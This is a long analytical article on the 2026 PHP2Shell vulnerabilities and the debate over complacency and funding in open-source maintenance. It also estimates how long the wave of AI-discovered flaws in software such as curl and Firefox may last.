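Taking a site offline is more reliable but much more disruptive. Government agencies in the Netherlands and Finland did so, as did the Internet Archive and some Japanese banks and airlines. Because attackers were slower than expected, many of these organisations could probably have stayed online behind a filter until they had patched. They could not have known that on the morning of the release, when details of the flaws were leaking and the patch was not yet out. But if Prince is right that there will be an alarm every week, a bank cannot take its website offline each time.

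Automatic updates can reduce this delay by installing a patch within about a day of the distributor publishing it. They would also have installed the November fixes without anyone having to follow the news. They do not help with a version that no longer receives patches, or with an image or device whose publisher has not rebuilt it.

Many companies avoid automatic updates because a patch can break a working system, and the risk grows with the number of patches. Daniel used the example of a 1% chance that any one patch causes a failure. A company installing two patches a month would then have a 21% chance of at least one failure in a year, rising to 62% at eight a month. Most failures will be minor, but one in a payment system or an air traffic network can do more damage than many hacks.

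A series of outages between 11 and 17 November drew attention to this risk. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026), the Associated Press reported failures at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, along with a network fault that caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patching can cause faults, but the National Security Agency's outage was the only one that an official attributed to it.

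Companies can reduce the risk without going back to weeks of testing by installing a patch on a few servers, watching them for some hours and then updating the rest, with the old version ready in case something fails. This takes money and staff, which small organisations often lack, so automatic updates are still the better choice for most of them. Waiting for an official deadline is too slow. The US government gave its agencies until 29 October to install the PHP patches, five days after most of the firewall break-ins that Dream found.

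## Was it complacency?

In a Semafor column on 23 October, two days after the PHP release, Albergotti blamed people, under the headline "Human complacency creates the AI age's biggest problems". According to the summary below the headline, the bugs were more than a decade old and PHP is 30 years old.

Concluding from the bugs' age that people were complacent requires two more assumptions: that people could have found and fixed the flaws during those years, and that they didn't bother because websites kept working. This is a reconstruction of Albergotti's argument, not Albergotti's wording. If both assumptions hold, AI exposed a problem that people had made for themselves. *AI Found the PHP Hole In the Internet* (Bordoloi, 2026) defends AI in much the same way, comparing it to someone who deserves a homeowner's gratitude for pointing out an existing gap behind the hedge.

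The age of the bugs doesn't settle whether people were complacent, because a flaw can survive for 17 years without anyone noticing it. Albergotti's summary says OpenAI's models discovered the bugs that week, but a PHP developer had noticed signs of one of them in 2024. That helps the charge of complacency, because people can't be complacent about a flaw they have never seen.

### What would count as complacency

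Complacency here means not acting on a known risk, despite being able to, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Several other causes look the same to an outsider, because each leaves an old flaw unfixed, but they require different remedies.

| Explanation | Why the flaw stayed | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | People knew the risk and could act, but nothing had gone wrong yet | Deadlines, or someone who can insist |
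| Ignorance | Nobody knew about the flaw | More searching |
| Lack of means | People knew but lacked money, time or skill | Funding and training |
| Defensible trade-off | On the facts available, acting looked worse than waiting | Better evidence of the danger |
| Free-riding | Companies used the software and left others to pay for its upkeep | Payment in proportion to use |

More than one explanation can be right. PHP's developers, the companies that use PHP and the owners of outdated servers knew different things and had different options, so each group should be judged separately.

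### The flaw PHP's developers knew about

The 2024 audit is evidence against complacency. It was the first comprehensive audit of PHP's core in over a decade, and PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025) stresses that no emergency had prompted it. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the auditors reported 27 issues, 17 of which affected security. They rated three of the 17 high, five medium and nine low.

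The budget covered only the most critical parts of the code, and in April 2025 the Foundation invited companies to sponsor a fuller audit. The next outside audit the Foundation mentions, which Calif carried out and OpenAI paid for, began almost 16 months later.

The out-of-memory problem surfaced during the repairs that followed the audit. The PHP Foundation says that problems with clearer effects took priority because nobody could point to a concrete attack. Every repair the security team designed risked breaking PHP programs, helping attackers knock servers offline, or forcing changes to third-party extensions, which are add-ons to PHP. In *A structural failure*, Constantin (2026) puts the number of affected extensions in the thousands.

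PHP could refuse to supply more memory and let the code that asked for it handle the refusal. But extension authors have long assumed that PHP either supplies the memory or ends the request, so their code may not be able to do that. PHP could also let the code finish its current step before stopping it, but the request could then exceed its memory limit, and an attacker could send many such requests to exhaust the server. The October fix includes a second, higher limit to contain that danger.

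The team decided by consensus, and its members feared choosing badly. The few who knew the engine (PHP's core) well had other responsibilities, so work on the repair kept stalling. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision process and lack of resources.

Greig, writing more harshly in The Record, said officials decided against acting in 2024 and "took no action." The Foundation's text contradicts this, because developers designed several competing repairs, though they released no fix. Greig quotes the passage about the stalled work in the same article. Still, the Foundation does not say when work on the repair began or how long the pauses lasted. About two years passed between the first signs and Calif's report, so there may have been long stretches when nobody was working on it.

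The best evidence of complacency is that after that report, the developers made the repair their top priority and had a proposed fix in 45 days, although all the old drawbacks still applied. They had apparently been able to fix the flaw for some time but needed to see a working attack first.

However, the team had also grown. The Foundation appointed Volker Dusch as its AI security engineer in May 2026, and Alexandre Daubois joined in July to help with security reports. Several people worked on the fix full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock, which the Foundation says would have been impossible without its funding. Calif's proof also changed the trade-off, because breaking working websites is much easier to justify once someone has taken over a server than when the danger is theoretical.

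Fear of shipping the wrong fix can cause the same delay as complacency, though the two are almost opposites. A developer whose fix breaks thousands of websites will hear about it that day, but may never hear about a theoretical flaw left in place. If a fix also needs everyone's agreement, waiting becomes the easiest choice.

The Foundation's public statements were more reassuring than the facts justified. In the April 2025 audit results, it wrote that PHP's developers had "addressed all identified issues", while the out-of-memory problem still had no fix. The statement may be literally true, since the Foundation says a developer, not the auditors, noticed that problem. But the same announcement mentions four CVE numbers and describes only three. If the fourth was assigned to the auditor Mihail Kirov's more serious finding, which was still unpublished in October 2026, "addressed" was too strong.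 The Foundation was right to keep the details of an unfixed flaw secret, but it could have done so without telling users that everything was taken care of.

The charge of complacency is strongest for the first half of 2026. In 2024 the developers could reasonably believe that very few people had the skill to exploit the flaw. By May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) was warning that AI tools were helping people find vulnerabilities faster and would become more accessible to "bad actors". The obvious next step was to revisit old bugs that had seemed too hard to exploit, starting with this one, which was in the code that handles nearly every request. But the Foundation says the repair became the top priority only on 11 August.

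A more charitable explanation for those months is that the main failure was poor communication. The security team works separately from the Foundation, which now says that a serious flaw with a stuck fix would reach its leadership "much sooner". This implies that its leaders learned of the out-of-memory flaw late. The people worried about AI may not have known about the flaw, and those who did may not have thought enough about AI.

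### The flaw nobody had reported

Some press accounts say that PHP's developers had long known about both flaws. Zack Whittaker of TechCrunch, excerpted in The Week, wrote that the bugs had been known for years but "weren't considered exploitable". The PHP Foundation dates only the out-of-memory flaw to 2024 and mentions no sign of the stale-state flaw before the August reports. It could have left something out, but it had little to gain by hiding earlier knowledge of one flaw after admitting to a two-year delay on the other. On the available evidence, nobody knew about the stale-state flaw before August 2026, so it went unfixed out of ignorance.

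A weaker charge of complacency is still fair. PHP's core is a large, old C program, and memory errors are common in C, so any programmer could have guessed that it contained some. Going more than a decade without a comprehensive audit was therefore a known risk. But the 2024 auditors evidently missed the stale-state flaw, as did, apparently, the scan with Claude Mythos in early 2026, so an earlier audit might have missed it too.

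### How many other reports looked harmless?

In 2024 the developers had a long list of problems, and the out-of-memory flaw was one of the vaguer ones, so the warning that mattered was harder to pick out then than it is in hindsight.

Their current workload gives some idea of the difficulty they faced. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team closed 106 reports without a CVE number, and some of these described real bugs or suggested useful ways to strengthen PHP. Daubois says the team keeps these as "hardening" work, meaning changes that make the code sturdier without fixing a proven vulnerability. The out-of-memory problem would have fitted that description in 2024. Daubois does not say how many hardening items there are, and nobody can know how many will turn out to be dangerous.

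The team could not give them all the treatment PHP2Shell received. Five 71-day repairs, one after another, would take almost a year and leave no time for other work.

Even so, the flaw's location gave the developers a reason to rank it highly without hindsight. Suppose a flaw in PHP's memory management has a 1% chance of being exploitable and affects 70% of websites, while a flaw in an obscure extension has a 50% chance and affects 0.1%. The first puts an expected 0.7% of websites at risk and the second 0.05%, so the first flaw is 14 times as important. But nobody in 2024 could tell whether the chance was 1% or a thousandth of that.

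It would have been cheaper to find out whether the flaw was dangerous. Calif proved that it was in 12 days, far less time than the repair took. In 2024, the same work would have required a rare specialist and probably more time, but it would have been a better use of money than designing several repairs and releasing none. By early 2026, AI had made the test affordable for a small project.

### The companies that rely on PHP

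The Foundation is tiny compared with the businesses that depend on it. It received $683,550 in 2024, the year of the audit, according to the PHP Foundation's *Impact and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). In 2025 it received $730,534 in donations and spent $784,376. OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million in model use alone, more than one and a half times the Foundation's 2025 donations.

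The PHP Foundation (2026) counts 536 sponsors and individual contributors in its report on that year. If they gave all the donations, that was about $1,360 each on average, though a few large sponsors probably gave much of the total. When the PHP Foundation (2025) thanked its sponsors that December, the top tier was Automattic, which runs WordPress.com; JetBrains, which makes programming tools; and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. Laravel and GoDaddy made up the second tier.

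Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services host many PHP sites, were in neither tier, but they have supported open-source security in other ways. Microsoft and Google launched Alpha-Omega, a programme that gave the Foundation a grant in 2026, and Google owns Wiz, which reported some of the PHP2Shell bugs.

These companies did not know about the flaws, but they could easily have learned that PHP depended on a small group with little money, because the Foundation publishes its finances and regularly asks for sponsors. Any large technology company could also have easily afforded to double the Foundation's income. These facts satisfy two parts of the definition of complacency, but it is less clear that companies held back funding because nothing had gone wrong.

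Free-riding is a better explanation, since a company receives PHP's patches whether or not it pays. Suppose 1,000 companies would each lose $1 million in a serious attack, and a $100,000 donation would reduce the chance of that attack by one percentage point. The donation would save each company an expected $10,000, so none has a financial reason to make it alone, although together they would save $10 million. A company could therefore understand the danger and still not donate.

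In *Who Keeps the Web Running?*, Hamerel (2026) argues that large companies should contribute in proportion to what they take. Hamerel writes for Les-Tilleuls.coop, a French worker cooperative of just over 80 people that sponsors the Foundation. The cooperative has an interest in the outcome because it created FrankenPHP, a PHP application server that the Foundation officially supports. But its sponsorship shows that a fairly small firm can afford to help.

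Donations over the next year or two should help tell the two explanations apart. If companies were merely complacent, the October scare should persuade many to start paying. If they were free-riding, they still have the same incentive to let others pay, and donations will probably fall back once people forget about PHP2Shell.

### Owners of outdated servers

Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* also uses the word "complacency", but mainly to describe the people who build and run websites. It acknowledges that the Foundation is short of staff but argues that lazy development and administration are a deeper problem.

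The definition fits many owners of sites that run end-of-life versions. PHP publishes the date when support for each version will end, newer versions are free, and an outdated site usually keeps working, so its owner sees no reason to act. Support for PHP 7.2 ended in November 2020, so anyone still using it in October 2026 had gone almost six years without official security fixes. PHP 8.1 is a milder case, because its support ended only in December 2025 and a business might have been partway through an upgrade.

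Other owners have better reasons for not upgrading. A newer version of PHP can break an old site, and a small shop whose programmer left years ago may have nobody to repair it. Some owners do not know they are running PHP, and others pay a distributor to keep fixing an old version.

Outdated servers also did not cause the emergency on 21 October. Until the patches came out that afternoon, even servers running the newest version of PHP had the two flaws. Neglect by owners matters more after the patches, because many outdated servers will never get a fix.

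### Would more money have prevented it?

Most commentators who looked for causes other than complacency cited money. In the Guardian column that The Week excerpts, Chris Stokel-Walker wrote that the developers had found the flaw "too expensive and too tricky to fix", and that the "easy solution" is for large technology companies to pay. Quintin wants corporations to contribute people as well as money, because so much depends on a few volunteers working in their free time.

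But some of PHP's developers are paid. Those paid by the Foundation made roughly 42% of all changes to PHP's core in 2025, and a Foundation contractor noticed the out-of-memory flaw. The repair stalled even though some of the people involved were paid.

In *Who pays for the next pull request review?*, Robertson (2026) warns that more paid hours will not settle a disagreement about design. Robertson used to choose open-source projects for GoDaddy to fund, including the PHP Foundation, and now works for a web host. More paid hours would clearly be useful, since in 2025 the Foundation's contractors reviewed or commented on 1,685 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from other people, nearly five a day. But Robertson advises funders to check whether a change is waiting for a reviewer or for someone with the authority to decide.

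More money could have paid for a fuller audit in 2024, or for a specialist to test whether the flaw was exploitable, and freed the few engine experts from other work. But adding experts under the same consensus rule might have led to more objections. Stokel-Walker is right that large companies should pay more, but the repair needed more than money.

Money also takes time to have an effect, because few programmers have the right skills. In *2027 Applications for Contractors are Open*, the Foundation's call for new developers, Barron (2026) says applicants need experience with C and systems programming, not just with writing programs in PHP. Ideally, they have also contributed to PHP's core and written extensions. The Foundation wants help with security, reviews and parts of the core that nobody currently maintains. Applications closed two hours before the October patches came out, so most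 of the publicity came too late to attract candidates.

Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic focused on one volunteer, Ondřej Surý, who lives in the Czech Republic. Surý's name kept appearing on Reddit and X as administrators rushed to update, according to the passage Heer quotes. In The Week's excerpt, Warzel calls him an "unsung hero" on whom the welfare of the entire internet depends.

Surý packages PHP so that other people can install it, as Moren (2026) explains in *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer*, though the earlier description could suggest that he writes PHP's security fixes. A popular source of updates for Ubuntu has "ondrej" in its name. Relying on one volunteer is risky, because an illness or a holiday could delay a patch for many servers. The sensible remedy is to pay Surý and train a replacement, but this would not have made PHP's developers agree on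 a repair any sooner.

In *Wir stehen auf den Schultern vieler kleiner Giganten*, Kastl (2026) thinks the internet is broken even when it is running normally, and blames much of this on the lopsided social structure of the digital world. This fits the PHP case better than Albergotti's headline does. A repair can stall for months among conscientious people if they are few and busy and each can hold up a decision.

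### What the Foundation changed

The PHP Foundation says PHP's security team is changing its rules so that a majority can decide and members are encouraged to compromise. This is the most important reform since the repair stalled, and one of the easiest to make. If the team had worked this way in 2024, it could have picked one of the competing repairs. But a majority could also overrule the one person who has noticed a problem. The October fix was incomplete even after weeks of review, so the team will need to keep testing its decisions after it makes them.

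Greig reports that the Foundation listed dozens of internal changes meant to prevent a similar situation. Warning its leadership earlier may prove as useful as majority voting, because someone outside the disagreement can set a deadline or find money for an outside opinion.

Much of the reorganisation came before the emergency. In May 2026 the Foundation used the Alpha-Omega grant to create an Ecosystem Security Team, under Dusch, to help the maintainers of PHP software handle the large number of AI-generated reports. The team also looks for ways to protect projects that no longer have an active maintainer. Daniel Scherzer joined in September to work on hardening, so the team now has someone to deal with bugs that look harmless but might not be. A complacent organisation would not have taken these steps, but they came too late to stop PHP2Shell.

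Hamerel reports that the Foundation is asking companies, web hosts, cloud providers and public institutions to pay according to how much they depend on PHP. The principle is fair, but payment is voluntary and a company can't tell from the principle how much it owes. The request would be harder to ignore if the Foundation published a suggested contribution for each size of business.

A week before the release, Daubois had made the same appeal, warning that without more funding everyone faced a growing risk of exploits. By then the security team had known about PHP2Shell for two months but could not mention it. The grant that funded the Ecosystem Security Team paid for Dusch's post for only six months, and part of the job was to work out how to keep the team going when the money ran out.

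## How long the gap could last

Matthew Prince expects about two years of frightening disclosures, after which software should be safer. Whether he is right depends largely on how many flaws remain hidden in existing software and how fast programmers are adding more, neither of which anyone can observe directly.

### Finite stock or continuing supply

Old software may hold a finite stock of flaws. If so, AI would find them quickly, maintainers would fix them, and discoveries would then fall because few flaws remained.

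Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues for this view. (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maintainers have a fix.) Automated tools used to miss many flaws that a skilled person could find. That favoured attackers, who could spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to protect the whole program. If AI can cheaply find everything a person can, attackers lose most of that advantage. Mozilla had not come across any type of flaw that people could find and Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not. It also had not seen the model find anything that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find them all.

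The other possibility is that the supply of flaws continues, because better models keep finding subtler ones and new code keeps adding more. *ai and the artisan vulnerability researcher*, a reply to Mozilla from the security company Root Evidence, says that "perfect code will never exist". That is probably true, but the surge could end long before code is perfect. A more serious problem, which Mozilla raises in a footnote, is that as AI writes more of a program, the code may become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding its bugs may grow as fast as the tools improve.

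Both views imply a flood of discoveries in 2026, so the flood doesn't support one over the other. They differ on what happens after maintainers have fixed the first few thousand flaws.

### A backlog with invented numbers

A simple example shows what the length of the surge depends on. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose a body of software contains 1,000 hidden flaws. Each month AI finds 10% of those still hidden, programmers accidentally write 20 new ones, and maintainers fix up to 50. AI finds 100 flaws in the first month and 92 in the second, and the monthly number gradually falls towards 20. At that point 200 flaws are still hidden, and AI finds flaws as fast as programmers add them.

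The backlog consists of flaws that AI has found but nobody has fixed. After *n* months it is 800 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) − 30*n*, until it reaches zero. It grows while AI finds more than 50 flaws a month, peaks at about 220 flaws after ten months, and clears after about 25 months.

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | Peak backlog | Backlog clears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 221 in month 10 | Month 25 |
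| AI finds 20% of hidden flaws each month | 509 in month 9 | Month 30 |
| After a year, a new model reveals 500 flaws the old one could not see | 389 in month 21 | Month 43 |
| A new model does this every year | Higher every year | Never |
| Programmers write 40 new flaws a month | 330 in month 18 | Month 60 |
| One fix in five fails and goes back in the queue | 337 in month 14 | Month 40 |
| Maintainers fix up to 75 a month | 55 in month 4 | Month 9 |
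| Maintainers fix up to 100 a month | None | No backlog forms |

Doubling the speed of discovery more than doubles the peak but delays the end by only five months. Faster discovery makes hidden flaws known sooner, but the total number of unfixed flaws, hidden and known, still falls by 30 a month because maintainers fix 50 and programmers add 20.

The most important assumption is therefore the margin by which monthly fixes exceed new flaws. If maintainers fix 50 flaws a month, doubling the number of new ones from 20 to 40 cuts the margin from 30 to 10, and the backlog lasts five years instead of two. If new flaws reach 50 a month, the backlog never clears. Flaws that only a better model can find have the same effect as newly written ones. An extra 500 of them a year is about 42 a month, which, added to the original 20, makes 62, more than the maintainers can fix.

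AI-assisted fixing does the most to reduce the backlog. Raising the repair limit from 50 to 75 cuts the peak backlog by three-quarters. But the limit has to count only finished repairs, because a draft patch waiting for review doesn't shrink the backlog.

The example treats all flaws as equally serious and stops when the patch is written. Real servers would stay exposed until their owners installed the patch.

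### Repeated scans of curl

If old software is running out of flaws, repeated AI scans of the same program should find fewer over time. The best public test is curl, a free program for moving data across the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations. PHP was one of the first projects to use its code library. Several AI tools have searched curl's roughly 180,000 lines of code, and Stenberg publishes what they find.

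In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposes a way to tell when a project has few flaws left to find. Once tools have found nearly all the old flaws, they should report only recent ones, so the average age of newly found flaws should fall towards zero. The number of fixes should fall too. In April 2026 neither had started to fall for curl, and Stenberg concluded that the project was not close to that point.

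The next scan, of curl, looked more hopeful. By May, earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Someone with access to Mythos Preview then ran it on curl. It reported five vulnerabilities, apparently the five findings that VulnCheck described, and curl's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find because the first tools had found the easy ones, but that "we have not reached the end of this yet".

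He was right about the second part. On 24 June, AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, announced six more curl vulnerabilities, including the oldest ever reported in the program, which is a bad sign by Stenberg's test. That day's curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record, and the 14 October release fixed 22.

| Search of curl in 2026 | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
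|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 |
| A Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI, June | 22 issues | 1 by 12 June |
| AISLE, announced in June | Not given | 6 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The June figure for Trail of Bits comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, written about a week after the search ended, so the team may have confirmed more later. The table cannot show a trend, because the searches used different tools and amounts of effort.

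The October release gives stronger evidence against the idea that curl was nearly out of flaws. It fixed what Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, called one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. A malicious server could use it to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely because it required several unusual conditions. An Anthropic researcher found the flaw in September with the company's OSS Scanner, after more than a year of AI scans by others had missed it.

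In the invented example, discoveries fall by about 60% over the first 15 months. By November, curl had been through about 15 months of AI scanning, and the number of vulnerabilities fixed in a release had gone up. The example assumes a single tool that never improves, whereas the tools used on curl got better and many more people used them. By May, curl was receiving four to five times as many security reports as in 2024, according to Stenberg's figures in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026). Stenberg wrote in October, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), that he saw "no end" to them and expected no decrease for several months.

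AI has greatly increased the number of known flaws in curl, but more encouragingly, nearly all the additional ones are minor. By November curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, but as of October it had rated only one of that year's flaws "high". It had published just two others at that level since 2021.

The November scan fits this pattern. All five confirmed vulnerabilities were of low severity, and 36 of the other findings were ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the problems were trivial enough to make him reconsider taking part. Some of the decline is artificial, because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Many recent reports involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and Stenberg, in *Tag Archives*, calls the number of such combinations "almost infinite". Reports of such minor flaws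 could continue for years after dangerous ones have become rare.

One reader of Stenberg's April post predicted roughly this, expecting that by the end of 2026 serious reports would be as infrequent as a year earlier but minor ones would be more common. That was a good forecast for curl, although the minor reports were enough to exhaust the maintainers. They refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest, so a fall in reports that month would not show how many flaws remained.

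### Estimating what is still hidden

Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching another batch. If they mark 41 frogs and 6 of the next 62 they catch have marks, the pond holds about 41 × 62 ÷ 6, or 424. Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* explains how the security researcher Dan Geer applied this method to software flaws. If two teams search separately, a large overlap in the flaws they find suggests that few are left, and a small overlap suggests many.

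The evidence on how often searchers find the same flaws is mostly anecdotal. etn.se's *New problem* reports that different people can send maintainers the same flaw several days in a row, and four organisations found PHP's main flaw within ten weeks. This overlap makes the pool of flaws look smaller than it is, because the searchers use the same few models and so tend to look in the same places and may share blind spots. AISLE found six flaws weeks after Mythos Preview had found only one, which shows how much a different search can add.

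Rediscovery is also good news for defenders, because fixing a flaw that someone else would soon have found removes one that attackers were likely to find. If flaws were so numerous that nobody ever found the same one twice, fixing one would hardly slow an attacker down.

Geer's second method compares two searches of equal effort, with maintainers removing the flaws found in the first before the second begins. If the first search finds 80 flaws and the second 60, the original total was about 80² ÷ (80 − 60), or 320. Aggarwal and Singh also give an example in which an AI finds 800 flaws and then 720, which gives a total of 8,000. They conclude that vulnerabilities are "dense", meaning so numerous that fixing them one by one will not work. But the 800 and 720 are hypothetical, and Aggarwal and Singh both work for HackerOne, which sells help with managing vulnerabilities.

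This method gives an impossible result with Firefox's real numbers. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in early 2026, and Mythos Preview then found 271, so the formula gives a total of about minus two. The formula assumes that the two searches are equally good, but the second found more because the model was better.

A third search of Firefox, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The fall from 271 to 81 could mean that fewer flaws remain. But Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April alone, so the formula's estimate of about 387 original flaws is also wrong. Still, 81 new flaws is a lot for a program that Mozilla had been scanning intensively since February.

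Firefox's release totals do not show how long the gap could last. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, contained 167 security fixes, according to News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026). Two changes at Mozilla make this apparent improvement on April hard to interpret. Mozilla now releases new versions more often, which spreads the fixes over more releases. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla has also begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory bug its staff find. This pushes the count up.

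The workload is a better measure of whether the emergency is over. Mozilla wrote in April that it had "turned the corner". Seven months later, however, Firefox's developers were spending 27% of their engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*.

A better model can also make known bugs more dangerous. Aggarwal and Singh describe a test in which Anthropic gave two of its models the same Firefox flaws. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Maintainers may therefore have to review old bug reports again each time a new model comes out.

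The scans of curl and Firefox support a position between the two views. Any one tool fairly quickly runs out of serious flaws to find in a well-maintained program, but each better tool has so far found more. The surge will probably last as long as models keep improving at finding flaws, and then for some time while maintainers catch up. Curl and Firefox are also unusually well maintained, and projects that have never had an AI scan have yet to go through even the first round of discoveries.

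### Flaws in new code

The evidence is weakest for new code, which matters a great deal in the worked example. Lawfare reports that experts don't know whether AI-written code is safer than human-written code, riskier, or vulnerable in different ways, and that the security field lacks useful metrics for finding out.

Either result is plausible. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, says in Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* that AI-written code is often convoluted. If developers use AI to patch existing programs, he expects that people will stop understanding them and that new vulnerabilities will follow. But curl uses AI alongside human reviewers to check proposed changes, and Stenberg says it regularly catches bugs before they get into the program.

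Even if AI makes fewer mistakes per line, it may write so much code that the total rises. If code had half as many flaws per line but programmers produced three times as many lines, they would add 50% more flaws. One group recently used AI agents to rewrite curl in the programming language Rust. In about three weeks, the agents turned 185,000 lines into 340,000 for a reported $8,600, or about 2.5 cents a line.

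Rust prevents many of the memory errors that are common in C, the language of both curl and PHP. But Stenberg writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The original project also fixed about 200 bugs while the agents were working, and the copy had none of those fixes, so a rewrite like this can leave two programs to repair instead of one.

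### The year-2000 comparison

*Y2K 2.0* (Dash, 2026) compares the work that AI-discovered flaws now require with the effort to prepare software for the year 2000. In the 1990s, organisations discovered that many of their programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look the same as 1900. They spent years finding and correcting these programs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Like the year-2000 repairs, this repair work is vast and mostly boring, requires almost every organisation to take part, and needs no scientific breakthrough. Dash points out that many people later decided the year-2000 problem had never been real, because they did not see the work that prevented the damage. Similarly, if companies patch quickly now and few attacks succeed, the warnings could look exaggerated, and it could be harder to get money for the next round of repairs.

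The differences mostly make the present problem harder. In the 1990s everyone knew the deadline, so companies could easily justify a budget and couldn't postpone the work. A company deciding whether to replace an old server today has no such deadline. People then also knew what kind of mistake to look for, while AI is now finding many kinds of flaws, some in programs that their owners may not know they have.

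Nobody was trying to trigger the year-2000 bug early, so a bank could correct half its programs by 1998 and the other half in 1999 without extra danger. Today, attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw on every machine that has not yet installed it.

The number of year-2000 date bugs was also finite. Once programmers had learned to store four-digit years, they had little reason to create more, and better tools were not going to reveal subtler versions a year later. The year-2000 effort is good evidence that organisations can carry out a huge repair when they have to, but it gives little reason to expect that the current one will have an end date.

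Dash also suggests asking whether a device needs to be online at all. For some old equipment, disconnecting is better than patching because it blocks internet attacks even through flaws nobody has found yet.

### What favours defenders

The optimists still have a strong case, because developers can scan their code before they release it, when no attacker has seen it and no server is running it. In the worked example, catching half of the new flaws before release would clear the backlog in month 20 instead of month 25 and lower the number of flaws that stay hidden in the long run from 200 to 100.

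A complete fix is permanent, so attackers who relied on the flaw have to find another. PHP's November release showed that some fixes are incomplete, but people may now find those mistakes sooner. Stenberg says that whenever curl publishes a set of fixes, an "army" of researchers uses AI to look for similar mistakes and omissions.

Defenders also benefit well before every flaw is fixed, because many attacks need more than one flaw. To take over a computer through Firefox, an attacker usually needs one flaw in the code that displays pages and another in the sandbox around it. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of finding each, and the two chances are independent. The chance of finding both is then 64%. If repairs halve each chance to 40%, the chance of finding both falls to 16%, a quarter of what it was.

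AI companies give defenders a short head start. Science Focus cites an estimate by the AI Security Institute that openly available models are about six months behind the best ones. Criminals can run such models on their own machines. Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that AI companies cannot monitor them there. In the worked example, maintainers fix 300 flaws in six months and programmers add 120, so 820 would remain when attackers got the same tool. With twice the fixing capacity, about 625 would remain, all still hidden.

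Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Firefox largely meets that condition because it updates itself on most computers. But about three-quarters of the PHP servers that reveal their version run an unsupported one, and for many of them the gap will last until they are shut down.
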